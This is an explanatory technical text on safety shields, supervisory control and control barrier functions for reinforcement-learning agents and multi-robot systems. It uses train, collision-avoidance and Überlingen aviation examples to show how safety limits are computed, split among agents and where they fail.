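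The same kind of computation would apply if train A were a learner and train B its environment. The winning region would be the three states with A outside. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes the shield in such a game as the most permissive winning strategy, which corresponds to the least restrictive supervisor.

Alshiekh and colleagues work through the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and 0 to 1 litre a second flows out. The valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. The shield stops the learner from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because six litres could flow in before the valve may close again. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres. Between those levels, the learner can look for the schedule that uses the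 least energy. Even this small problem produces a game with 602 states.

A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the learner choose and replace the action if it is unsafe. Replacement also works for an agent that has finished training and has no information about the shield. However, the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay after training.

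The guarantee holds only if the environment behaves as the model allows. Alshiekh and colleagues count any play in which the environment departs from the model as a win for the agent, since the shield isn't required to work in such environments. If B could back into the section from the far end and the designer had left that out of the model, the shield would not protect against it. Their shields also enforce only safety, so although the agent always has at least one allowed action, that action may be to wait forever.

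Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested a shield against another moving agent. Their MiniGridSafe is a collection of small grid worlds that automatically generates the model a companion program, TempestPy, uses to compute the shield. In one world, a learner had to reach a goal while avoiding a patrolling adversary. The learner received 1 for reaching the goal, −1 if the adversary caught it and −0.01 for every step. The adversary followed a fixed route, but TempestPy computed the shield to allow no risk even if the adversary made the worst possible moves for the learner.

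Over five training runs, the shielded learner quickly learned to reach the goal and kept away from the adversary. The unshielded learner kept getting caught throughout training, and its reward stayed low.

This was a favourable test, because MiniGridSafe generated the model from the world itself, so the model included everything the adversary could do. More encouragingly, assuming the worst didn't paralyse the learner, although it had paralysed train A. Presumably the grid had enough room for the learner to stay out of the adversary's reach.

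### Permitting a small risk

Where there is less room, the designer may have to accept some risk. A probabilistic shield permits an action if the chance that it leads to disaster is at or below a threshold. Pranger and Könighofer calculate the risk of taking action *a* in state *s* as

risk(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *r*(*s*′).

The sum runs over the possible next states *s*′. *P* is the probability that the action leads to each state, and *r* is the lowest probability of disaster that the agent can achieve from there. If the model contains an adversary, *r* is calculated as if the adversary acts to make disaster as likely as possible. When no action meets the threshold, the shield permits the least risky one.

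Suppose A spends exactly two minutes in the section, and B gets one chance to move each minute. If B is far, it comes near with probability 0.1. If it is near, it enters with probability 0.5. If A enters while B is far, a crash requires B to come near in the first minute and enter in the second, so the risk is 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. If B is already near, the risk is 1 − 0.5², or 0.75. A shield with a threshold of 0.05 would therefore let A enter only while B is far.

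No railway would accept that threshold, and the risk accumulates because the shield applies it separately to each decision. After 20 such entries, the chance of at least one crash is 64 percent. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that their shield also ignores risks the agent has already taken, which keeps the computation manageable. A designer who wants to limit the total risk has to account for the number of decisions when setting the threshold.

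The shield also miscalculates risk if its probabilities are wrong. If B actually comes near with probability 0.3, the risk of entering while it is far is 0.15, three times what the shield calculated. Brorholt and colleagues study the case in which the designer knows which moves are possible but must estimate how likely they are. Their program counts how often each outcome occurs as the agent learns, and periodically recomputes the estimates and the shield. It can express each estimate as a range, so an action's risk can also be a range. If that risk is between 10 and 30 percent and the limit is 20 percent, a robust shield blocks the action and an optimistic one permits it.

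The robust shield blocks some safe actions only because the agent has rarely tried them, and the agent then never collects the data that would show they are safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield when it makes random exploratory moves, which it does on 5 percent of steps. As a result, the agent found better routes in two of their five simulated worlds. But the shield gives no protection on the exploratory steps, which would be hard to accept on a real railway.

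Each configuration ran 100 times. In a world where the agent collected rewards close to a gravity well, the final policies were unsafe in 99.2 percent of episodes when agents trained without a shield, compared with about 4 percent under the standard adaptive shield. The shield did less well in a world with another moving agent, where an aircraft had to avoid a plane that changed altitude at random. The final policies there were unsafe in 8.3 percent of episodes, above the shield's 5 percent threshold. Learning how the other plane moved took more data than learning about stationary hazards, and often no action met the threshold.

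That plane moved at random and did not react to the aircraft. But if B's driver adapts to A's restriction, as the second driver did at the crossing, the estimate of 0.1 is out of date, and more data from before the change would only increase the certainty the shield assigns to it.

### More agents, more states

The train model has six states, but each extra train like B multiplies the number by three. With ten such trains there are 118,098 states, and with twenty there are nearly 7 billion. In general, *p* agents with *n* states each have *nᵖ* combinations. The backward computation is fast relative to the number of states, but that number grows exponentially with the number of agents. Pranger and Könighofer's program examines states one by one, so it is practical only for small worlds.

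Engineers can partly solve this by leaving out everything that doesn't affect safety. They can also store a set of states as a formula instead of a list, much as "every state with A outside" describes half the train model, however many trains there are. Wonham and colleagues report that engineers have computed supervisors for the patient table of an MRI scanner, with a model of more than 6 billion states, and for a canal lock in the Dutch city of Tilburg. But in 2018 they still described industrial applications as few, mainly because suitable software was lacking.

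Splitting the specification can help too. Ramadge and Wonham describe a factory in which two machines fill a buffer and a third empties it. A single supervisor for all the rules about the buffer and repairs needs 96 states. Several smaller supervisors, including one that counts the free places not reserved for the working machines, together block exactly the same events. But small supervisors can also bring each other to a standstill, which is a bigger problem when they belong to different agents.

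*Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) instead analyses only the states that the agent could reach in the near future, and does so while the agent is running. The researchers tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, where a shield for every possible position would take too long to compute and too much memory to store.

A shield that looks only a short way ahead can fail to keep the agent safe. In one of Brorholt and colleagues' worlds, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but riskier one, each 100 steps long. With shields that looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, it took the riskier road and 40.1 percent of episodes were unsafe, compared with none when the shield looked 100 steps ahead.

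### When the supervisor cannot see everything

So far the supervisor has received the locations of both trains. Suppose the detector that reports B's approach breaks, so the supervisor receives a signal only when B enters or leaves the section. With the two- and three-minute times from before, A may still enter during the first minute after B leaves, because B can't be back within three minutes. After that, B might already have been near for some time, so A has to wait until B has passed through again.

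Missing information can also mean that there is no single least restrictive supervisor. Suppose a dispatcher can hold back train A or train B but can't see whether either has entered. Permanently banning either train is safe. Each ban lets in the train that the other keeps out, and neither can be relaxed safely. Combining the two sets of permissions would let both trains in. The argument that safe sets of behaviour combine into a larger safe set fails here, because the dispatcher would have to see what one train had done before deciding about the other.

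The calculations also become much harder. Tsitsiklis (1987), in *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems*, describes a system that produces *n* signals, each 0 or 1, and only afterwards reveals which one matters. The supervisor has to remember them all, which takes at least 2*ⁿ* states. For 30 signals that is over a billion, although the system itself needs only on the order of *n*² states. Tsitsiklis also proves that deciding whether a supervisor with incomplete information can avoid deadlock is PSPACE-hard, so it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Researchers generally expect that no fast method exists for all such problems. *On Prediction-Based Properties of Discrete-Event Systems* (2025) also uses an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially with the size of the system.

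In practice, engineers often use a supervisor that is stricter than necessary but easier to compute. Ramadge and Wonham, for example, describe two vehicles on a one-way track with four sections, which must never be in the same section at once. Detectors report every movement except the one from the first section to the second. The computed supervisor keeps the second vehicle in the station until the first has reached the last section, and never uses the stop light between the first two sections.

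## Set separate limits for several agents that fit together

A designer who controls several agents can limit all of them, and a limit on one may make it safe to relax the limits on the others. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a small example. Two agents each choose 0 or 1 at the same time, and only the joint action (1, 1) is unsafe. At the crossing, 0 would mean waiting and 1 would mean going. The team earns most from (1, 0).

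A central shield receives both choices before either takes effect, so it can allow all three safe joint actions. Separate shields cannot, because each gives its own agent a list of permitted actions, and the agents may combine those actions in any way. The allowed combinations therefore always form a rectangle in the table of joint actions, whereas the three safe ones form an L.

| Arrangement | Agent 1 may play | Agent 2 may play | Possible joint actions |
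|---|---|---|---|
| Central shield | Depends on agent 2 | Depends on agent 1 | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) |
| Separate shields, each safe against any partner | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Agent 2 promises always to play 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | (0, 0), (1, 0) |
| Agent 1 promises always to play 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) |

If each shield must be safe against any partner, the team is limited to (0, 0). A promise from agent 2 lets agent 1 act freely again, so the team can reach its best result. But someone has to decide which agent makes the promise, and a promise from agent 1 would rule out that result.

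### One shield for all the agents

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) starts with a central shield, which checks the learners' joint action at every step. If the joint action is unsafe, the shield substitutes a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible, and it penalizes the agents whose actions it changed. For example, if an agent in a corridor tries to move into a cell where its neighbour is staying put, the shield keeps the agent where it is and deducts 1 from its reward.

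Penalties alone worked less well than a shield. Two agents had to reach their targets on four small maps without colliding, and with a shield they never collided. Without one, raising the collision penalty under a simple learning method did not reliably prevent collisions, and on two maps the agents stopped trying to reach their targets. A better learning method still produced occasional collisions on every map.

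The researchers could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on these maps, so they also gave each small block of the map its own shield. An agent at the edge of a block must request to move from one shield to the next, and it can cross only if both shields allow it. In two navigation tasks with four agents, this prevented every collision over 20,000 training episodes. Unshielded agents collided about 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in the other. But each shield must receive the choices of every agent in its block before any of them moves, so the agents need a fast, reliable link.

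### Splitting a shield among the agents

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, remove that link by computing a central shield in advance and splitting it into one shield per agent. The split must ensure that every combination of individually permitted actions is safe, and that each agent's shield can track the situation without information about the other agents' actions. Tracking can fail even when all the actions are safe. For example, if water flows through an open valve only some of the time, an agent that sees no flow can't tell whether another agent has closed the valve.

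For each situation, their program starts with one safe joint action and tries adding individual actions one at a time. It keeps an action only if every new combination is safe and no shield would lose track. In the example with 0 and 1, if the program starts from (0, 0), letting agent 1 play 1 adds only (1, 0), which is safe. Letting agent 2 play 1 as well would add (1, 1), which is unsafe, so the program leaves that action out.

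If the program had considered agent 2 first, agent 2 would have received the freedom instead. Melcer and colleagues call this giving one agent the "right of way". The order is arbitrary and doesn't depend on reward, so the program can easily favour the wrong agent.

Splitting the shield rules out few additional joint actions on average. In grid worlds where two agents had five actions each, the central shield allowed an average of 23.30 of the 25 joint actions, and the split shields allowed 22.07. The agents never collided under either version, and their rewards were usually similar. The average probably understates the drawback, though, because agents far apart can do almost anything, and the split shields are stricter mainly when the agents are close together, which is when coordination matters.

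Any mistakes in the central shield also carry over to the separate limits. Melcer and colleagues report writing several versions of their models with subtle but serious bugs before getting them right.

### Promises in a fixed order

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, use assume-guarantee reasoning instead of building a central shield. Each agent guarantees something on the assumption that the other agents keep their own guarantees.

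The main example is a line of cars. Each controlled car must keep the gap to the car in front above 0 and below 200 metres, and a crash brings both cars to a halt. A car in the middle cannot guarantee its own gap, because the car behind might hit it and leave it unable to move. A suitable shield exists if the car behind is assumed not to hit it. The rearmost car has no car behind it, so its shield needs no such assumption. That shield prevents it from hitting the next car, which is what the next car's shield assumes, and so on up the line.

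Computing separate shields takes much less time than computing one central shield. With three cars, two of them controlled, and a maximum gap of 200 metres, the central shield was less than 3 percent complete after 12 hours. When the researchers cut the maximum gap to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate ones took 3 seconds. At 200 metres, they computed one local shield in 6.5 seconds and reused it for all nine controlled cars in a line of ten.

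Keeping the cars safe reduced their performance somewhat. The researchers scored the cars on the total size of their gaps, with smaller being better. The shielded cars scored 26,435, while the best unshielded policy scored 16,854 by driving very close and risking a crash.

In Brorholt and colleagues' method, each agent may rely only on agents earlier in the fixed order, so no two agents' promises can depend on each other. Without this rule, agents could keep all their promises and still crash. Suppose each vehicle at the crossing promises to wait if the other waits. If both go, they crash, but neither has broken its promise, because the other did not wait.

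However, some tasks have no suitable order, such as when two robots each need the other to give way at different times. Brorholt and colleagues also wrote the promises by hand, and they call finding good ones "an art".

### Promises that rely on each other

Adalat and colleagues allow loops by checking all the promises together. They call each agent's promise a local obligation. It is a rule about what must always hold or never happen, expressed in terms of facts assigned to that agent. A contract contains one obligation per agent, and a program tests it as follows:

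1. Check that the obligations together imply the safety rule for the whole team.
2. Add a monitor for each obligation to the model. The monitor switches permanently to "broken" once the agent has violated the obligation beyond repair. A state of this larger model, the product, records the situation in the world and the condition of every monitor.
3. Remove every state in which a monitor is broken.
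4. In each remaining state, look for a rectangle, which is a non-empty list of actions for each agent such that every combination leads only to remaining states. If there is none, remove the state.
5. Repeat step 4 until nothing changes. If the starting state is still there, the contract is certified.

Each agent's shield then enforces that agent's side of the rectangle. The procedure is like the backward computation for train A, except that it finds lists that are safe in combination.

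In the example, suppose agent 2 is obliged to always play 0. The monitor stays intact under the rectangle that lets agent 1 play 0 or 1 and agent 2 play only 0, but adding 1 to agent 2's list would break it. The lists can also differ from state to state, so agents can take turns.

The promises at the crossing failed because each applied only while the other vehicle was waiting. A certified contract avoids this because each shield enforces its list whether or not anyone else has kept a promise. The proof is by induction. The starting state is one of the remaining states, and from any remaining state, every permitted combination of actions leads to a remaining state. No monitor ever breaks, so every obligation holds, and so does the team's safety rule. Without communication, this works only if each agent can determine its own list from what it observes.

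### Choosing a contract during learning

There may be many certified contracts, and the one with the longest lists isn't necessarily the best. A stricter contract can make coordination easier to learn by removing choices that would only confuse the agents. The program therefore tries contracts in blocks of five or ten training episodes and measures the team's average reward. Once it has tried them all, it chooses the one with the highest score,

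score = *m* + *β*√(log(1 + *N*)/*n*).

Here *m* is the contract's recent average reward, *n* is the number of blocks it has had, and *N* is the total for all contracts, with a minimum of 1. Older blocks count for less because the agents have improved since. A larger *β* favours contracts that the program has tried less often.

The program switches contracts only between episodes and uses only certified ones, so the agents stay safe throughout training. If one of these contracts permits the best safe behaviour, the team can in principle achieve it. Adalat and colleagues do not prove that the program will select that contract, or that the agents will learn the behaviour.

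### How contract shields performed

They compared 15 algorithm variants in six simulated tasks. The table shows whether each task's safety rule could be enforced with ordinary separate shields, which must be safe whatever the other agents do.

| Task | Controlled agents | Ordinary separate shields possible | Contracts considered | Contracts certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatland (trains) | 2 | Yes | 4,097 | 337 |
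| Level-Based Foraging | 2 | Yes | 4,097 | 390 |
| Car Platoon | 2 | Yes | 12,001 | 22 |
| Connector (routes on a grid) | 2 | No | 4,097 | 81 |
| RWARE (warehouse robots) | 2 | No | 1,369 | 16 |
| Pressure Plate | 3 | No | 2 | 1 |

Where ordinary shields were possible, contract shields earned more reward and came close to the results of a centrally controlled team with a central shield. The other three tasks could not be shielded without promises between agents. In Connector, one agent has a reserved route but can't force the other to stay off it. In the warehouse, an empty robot must not block one that is carrying a requested shelf, and whether it blocks the other can depend on both robots' moves in the same step.

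In Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, goes through to a goal. Until the goal is reached, a runner in or beyond a doorway must have a way back. If a holder might step off its plate at any moment, the runner can never safely enter. The shield used for comparison kept the runner out of the doorways, which also kept it from reaching the goal. The certified contract requires each holder not to leave its plate before the goal is reached and the runner to keep a way back, so the runner can go through.

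These tests are better evidence for the certification than for the selection. Pressure Plate had only one certified contract, so there was nothing to select. No task had more than two certified contracts that required anything stricter than the team's safety rule. The tests also had only two or three controlled agents, and the product model contains the whole world and every monitor. Ordered promises greatly reduce the computation, while Adalat and colleagues' contracts mainly help by permitting more useful behaviour.

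The guarantee also requires that the agents cooperate and share the team's objective, and that the finite model include everything relevant to safety. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, presents a way to learn a shield when no model is available, but then the designer has no model in which to certify a contract beforehand.

Most importantly, every agent must run its shield. If agent 2 is another company's robot, its promise to play 0 is only an assumption, and both agents may play 1 at the same time. Restricting agent 1 to 0 would have been safe whatever agent 2 did. A contract therefore gives the team more freedom but makes each agent depend on the others' shields.

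### What each supervisor can see

Control engineers studied a similar problem long before anyone built shields for learning agents. In *Think globally, act locally*, Rudie and Wonham (1992) considered systems in which the specification covers the whole system but each controller acts locally. They found a necessary and sufficient condition for suitable controllers to exist. The condition depends on co-observability, which means that whenever an event must be blocked, at least one controller able to block it can tell from its own observations that it should.

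Suppose trains A and B each have a supervisor that observes and controls only its own train. Once A is inside the single-track section, B must be kept out. Only B's supervisor can do that, and it can't observe where A is, so the specification is not co-observable. The designer can fix this by letting each supervisor observe the other train's position. Letting each supervisor stop the other train would work equally well, since A's supervisor could then stop B whenever A was inside.

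A computer can check whether a specification is co-observable. If it isn't, the designer might look for supervisors that enforce a stricter one. But Klaus Schmidt, in a university lecture handout, cites a 2004 proof by Stavros Tripakis that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case. Tripakis and the other researchers who split central shields give this difficulty as a reason for starting with a central one. Adalat and colleagues avoid it by searching a finite list of contracts, so a failed search doesn't prove that no suitable contract exists.

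Limited vision also costs performance when safe shields do exist. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, tested two agents that moved at random on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles. Without shields, they collided in 72.7 percent of runs. With shields they never did, but their success in reaching their targets depended on how far they could see:

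- With a view of two cells in each direction, both agents reached their targets in 92.9 percent of runs.
- With no view of neighbouring cells, they succeeded in 29.5 percent. In another 32.5 percent, a shield ran out of actions that it could guarantee to be safe.

A more cautious shield never ran out of safe actions, but it often kept the agents in place, and they reached their targets in only about 5 percent of runs. Memory can partly make up for poor vision. Yang and Yoshida show that even two blind agents can pass each other safely if their shields follow a fixed timetable.

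### The Überlingen collision

Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which warns crews of possible collisions independently of air traffic control. Each aircraft's unit tracks nearby aircraft by radio. It first warns the crew with a traffic advisory, and if the danger grows it issues a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb. When both aircraft have the system, their units coordinate by radio so that one issues "climb" and the other "descend". The two advisories work like a contract, because each crew's manoeuvre is safe on the assumption that the other crew also complies.

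On the night of 1 July 2002, one crew did not comply. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 69 people were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, under the control of a centre in Zurich. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last 50 seconds before the collision.

| Time (UTC) | Boeing | Tupolev |
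|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | | Controller begins telling the crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | Advisory to descend, which the crew follows | Advisory to climb, as the crew begins to descend |
| 21:35:03 | | Controller repeats the instruction |
| 21:35:10 | Advisory to descend faster | |
| 21:35:19 | Crew reports its descent to the controller | |
| 21:35:24 | | Advisory to climb faster |
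| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The instructor, who was in command, replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller also told them the Boeing was to their right, when it was to their left. He had given both instructions to descend before the Boeing's crew reported that they were descending too. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

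Either plan would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of impact, so it would have passed below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level, as the controller expected. Under the TCAS plan, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. Instead, the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

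The BFU identified two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the TCAS advisory. The BFU also found underlying problems. The Zurich centre's management had for years tolerated one controller working alone at quiet times of night while the other rested. The TCAS rules from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that ICAO's rules were ambiguous, so regulators and manufacturers interpreted the required procedures differently. The Tupolev's crew therefore had instructions from two sources and no consistent rule about which took priority.

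ICAO changed its procedures in 2003 to make clear that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. Engineers also changed TCAS so that it depends less on both crews complying. Version 7.1 checks whether each aircraft is responding to its advisory. If one isn't, the system can reverse the other's advisory. At Überlingen, this could have changed the Boeing's advisory from descend to climb. Earlier versions could also reverse advisories, but could fail to when two aircraft were descending together at nearly the same height. The European Union required airliners already in service to have version 7.1 by December 2015.

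## Limit moving machines and divide the duty to give way

Trains moved in distinct steps, so a computer could go through their positions one at a time. Robots, cars and drones move continuously, and engineers usually limit how fast they may approach danger. When two machines approach each other, the limit applies to their combined motion, so someone must decide how much each has to give way.

### Barrier functions and safety filters

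A barrier function, *h*, measures how far the agents are from danger. It is positive when they are safe and negative when they are not. For two robots, *h* could be the distance between them minus the smallest distance the designer will accept. The designer then requires

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*.

The left side is the rate at which *h* changes, and the gain *γ* is a positive number that the designer chooses. While the robots have plenty of room, *h* may fall quickly. As it shrinks, it must fall more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. Even if *h* always falls as fast as the constraint allows, the robots stay safe, because *h* then decays exponentially and never reaches zero.

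A safety filter applies this condition to a machine that already has a controller. The controller proposes a command, such as a speed, and if the command doesn't meet the condition, the filter replaces it with the closest one that does. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (Remy, Chang and Leung, 2026) gives the usual version, which minimizes the squared difference between the proposed command and its replacement. For many machines the condition is linear in the command, so a computer can solve this minimization fast enough to run the filter while the machine moves.

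### Two robots on a line

Two robots drive towards each other at speeds *v*₁ and *v*₂, where a negative speed means reversing. The gap shrinks at *v*₁ + *v*₂, so the condition becomes

*v*₁ + *v*₂ ≤ *γh*.

Suppose two machines have 2 metres to spare and the gain is 1 per second. They may then close at no more than 2 m/s. Each wants to advance at 3 m/s, which would close the gap at 6 m/s, so together they must slow down by 4 m/s.

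Several pairs of speeds satisfy the condition, such as 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or −1 and 3, so it doesn't determine how much each robot must give way. If each robot has its own filter, the designer must split the allowance between them beforehand, for the same reason that separate shields could not permit every safe joint action.

| Arrangement | First robot | Second robot | Closing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
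| Equal shares | 1 m/s | 1 m/s | 2 m/s |
| Second will not slow down, and the first allows for it | −1 m/s | 3 m/s | 2 m/s |
| Second will not slow down, but the first counts on an equal share | 1 m/s | 3 m/s | 4 m/s |
| Deviation weights of 3 and 1 | 2 m/s | 0 m/s | 2 m/s |

The guarantee fails in the third row. If the first robot keeps taking exactly half the allowance as the gap closes, the gap shrinks from 2 metres to zero in about 0.6 seconds, even though that robot follows its own rule throughout.

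The weights in the last row come from a filter that handles both robots together. Leaving out some minor terms, Remy and colleagues minimize

*w*₁(*v*₁ − 3)² + *w*₂(*v*₂ − 3)²

subject to the limit on closing speed. A larger weight makes it more costly for a robot to depart from its intended speed, so that robot gives way less. At the minimum, each robot's weight times its reduction in speed is the same. With weights of 3 and 1, the first robot therefore gives up 1 m/s and the second gives up 3.

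### Shares by manoeuvrability

Equal shares suit identical robots, but a robot that can't reverse or turn sharply may be unable to do its half. In *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a larger share to robots that could more easily return to their intended motion afterwards. Their program then reduces any share that a robot can't physically carry out. In the example, the pair must give up 4 m/s in total, so if the first robot could give up at most 1 m/s, its share could be at most a quarter. If the second could give up at most 2 m/s, no split would work, because together they could give up only 3 m/s.

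The researchers simulated five kinds of robot, from ones that could accelerate in any direction to car-like ones that could only drive forwards. The robots crossed an 11-metre square to random goals, in 50 trials for each team size. With 30 robots and equal shares, a robot's filter had no valid command 3.48 percent of the time. Setting shares by manoeuvrability cut this to 2.29 percent, and trimming cut it to 1.92 percent. The forward-only robots benefited most, with their rate falling from 13.47 to 6.62 percent, while the rate for the most agile robots hardly changed.

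The full method still averaged 5.1 breaches of the safety distance per trial with 30 robots. The breaches were shallow, averaging 1.8 centimetres, and the safety distance includes some padding around each robot. But the proof of safety assumes that every filter always has a valid command, which is not true in a crowd.

### Shares by auction

An agile robot may also be the one with the most urgent delivery. Corbin, Li and Rogers (2026), in *Allocating Corrective Control to Mitigate Multi-agent Safety Violations Under Private Preferences*, let robots bid for the right of way. The total correction needed, which they call the safety deficit, is 4 m/s in the example. The robots bid for shares of a credit that adds up to 1. When two robots meet, a robot with credit *c* makes 1 − *c* of the correction. Each winner pays the loss its bid causes the others, so, as in a second-price auction, a robot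 can't gain by misstating what the right of way is worth to it.

The researchers tested the auction with four small wheeled robots that drove at a constant speed and could only steer. One robot met each of the other three in turn. With each encounter, the researchers multiplied the value a robot placed on credit by eight, so a robot that had already swerved would bid more next time. The robot that met the other three won credits of 0.50, 0.71 and 0.92.

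| Robot | Extra turning with an ordinary joint filter | Extra turning with the auction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 radians | 3.4 radians |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| All four | 10.7 | 10.7 |

The robots kept their distance under both methods. The auction barely changed the total amount of turning and mostly moved it from robot 1 to robots 3 and 4. This is fairer by one standard, but it follows from the chosen bidding rule. The robots also bid at the start of an encounter, before the amount of avoidance needed is known, and the auction doesn't check that the losing robot can physically make its share of the correction. In the two-robot example, giving the first robot a credit of 0.92 would require the second to reverse at about 0.7 m/s.

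### Shares learned from drivers

Robots that share a road with people may need to divide the duty to give way as people do. Remy and colleagues estimated drivers' weights from INTERACTION, a dataset of drone recordings of traffic. They used five minutes of recordings from one busy intersection, which gave about 30,000 data points, and held back a fifth for testing.

Nobody can observe a driver's weight directly, so the researchers trained a neural network to propose weights, ran them through a safety filter and compared the resulting accelerations with what the drivers did. The network produces a range of possible weights because the same driver might push ahead or hold back. In one scene, a car that arrived later took on more of the duty as it neared the intersection, which fits the convention of first come, first served.

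With these weights, predictions one second ahead were off by 0.18 to 0.22 metres on average, depending on the version of the model. Assuming that every driver simply headed for the desired speed gave an error of 0.41 metres. A similar network that predicted accelerations directly, without weights, had an error of 0.14 metres, so the weights are useful mainly for explaining who gave way.

That explanation depends on knowing what each driver wanted. The study assumed that every driver wanted to go 10 m/s, so a driver who preferred to go slower could look like one who was giving way. Most cars in the recordings also held a steady speed, and two of the five versions learned to give everyone the same weight in every scene.

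### Making one agent responsible for each pair

Splitting every manoeuvre between two agents can waste effort, because both swerve when only one needs to. *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (Autenrieb and Spiller, 2025) assigns each encounter to a single agent where possible. Both agents estimate how far they would have to depart from their intended acceleration to avoid the other, and the one with the lower estimate gives way, unless it already has too many such duties. In simulations, teams of 3, 8 and 20 agents kept their distance from one another in a 6-metre square.

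*Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a central program to assign the duties to give way. The program solves an integer optimization problem in which each possible duty is either assigned (1) or not (0). In a simulation of 100 agents, all reached their goals in 7.50 seconds, compared with 22.60 seconds when every agent avoided every neighbour.

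That result is less general than it looks. The full problem was too slow to solve, so the researchers assumed that the burdens of an agent's duties add up. Each pair is then independent, and the best assignment gives the duty to whichever agent it burdens less, which two neighbours could work out for themselves. The simulation also left out limits on acceleration, so it doesn't show that real aircraft could fly those manoeuvres.

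Even an agent with the whole duty to give way has to estimate what its neighbour will do. Autenrieb and Spiller assume that a neighbour in radio contact will mirror the agent's avoiding manoeuvre, and that any other neighbour will hold its course. The safety proof from Autenrieb and colleagues holds only if the neighbour never accelerates towards the agent more than estimated. When one agent does all the avoiding, its neighbour has no reason to mirror it, so assuming that it will is dangerous. Assuming a steady course is safer but can also fail, for instance if the neighbour swerves towards the agent to avoid a third agent.

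### When no command is safe

A robot may be able to satisfy each of its limits separately but not all of them together. Suppose the second robot in the example does not slow down, so the first must reverse at 1 m/s or more. If a parked robot is behind the first, half a metre beyond the safety distance, the first may reverse at no more than 0.5 m/s, so no speed satisfies both limits.

*Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (Sah and Keshavan, 2026) provides a test that detects when a safety filter fails and identifies the cause. An ordinary filter would report only the failure. The test gives each limit a weight and compares the combined demand with the most that the motors could supply. A valid command exists only if the motors can meet the combined demand under every possible weighting.

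In the example, the limits are −*v*₁ ≥ 1 and *v*₁ ≥ −0.5. Adding them cancels the robot's speed and leaves 0 ≥ 0.5, which is false however powerful the motor is, so another agent has to move. A higher gain would let the robots approach each other faster and temporarily remove the conflict, but the conflict would return as the second robot came nearer.

Sah and Keshavan examined 52 such failures. In 94 percent of them, relaxing an interaction the test had identified restored a valid command. They also used the test to divide the duty to give way, choosing the shares that left the worst-placed robot with as much in reserve as possible. In 320 paired simulations, this reduced the share of control steps without a valid command from about 50 percent to 6.2 percent, and unsafe runs from 118 of 160 to 24 of 160. Failures can still occur because the test covers only one instant, so a robot can pass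 it while heading into a position where it will fail.

Weak motors can cause the same problem without a third robot. If the first robot can reverse at no more than 2 m/s and the second keeps approaching at 3 m/s, the first can meet the condition until they have 1 metre to spare, about 0.7 seconds later. After that, the gap shrinks by 1 m/s even if the first robot reverses at full speed, so the spare metre is gone in one second.

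Real robots can't change speed instantly, so engineers treat the unused part of the speed allowance, *γh* − (*v*₁ + *v*₂), as a second barrier function, which makes the robots begin to brake before the allowance runs out. With a gain of 1 per second, two robots each travelling at 3 m/s reach the limit with 6 metres to spare, and must then each slow down at 3 m/s² to stay within it. Halving the gain gives them 12 metres and requires only 1.5 m/s² each, but they also slow down earlier at every meeting.

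### Robots that stop for each other

With equal shares, the two robots in the example never collide, but they are in practice deadlocked and never get past each other. After three seconds they have 10 centimetres to spare and are each moving forward at 5 cm/s.

Unequal weights can make this division of duty fail. With weights of 3 and 1, the first robot advances at 1.5 m/s once the spare distance is nearly gone, and the second backs away at the same speed. This prevents a collision only if the second robot has room to back up.

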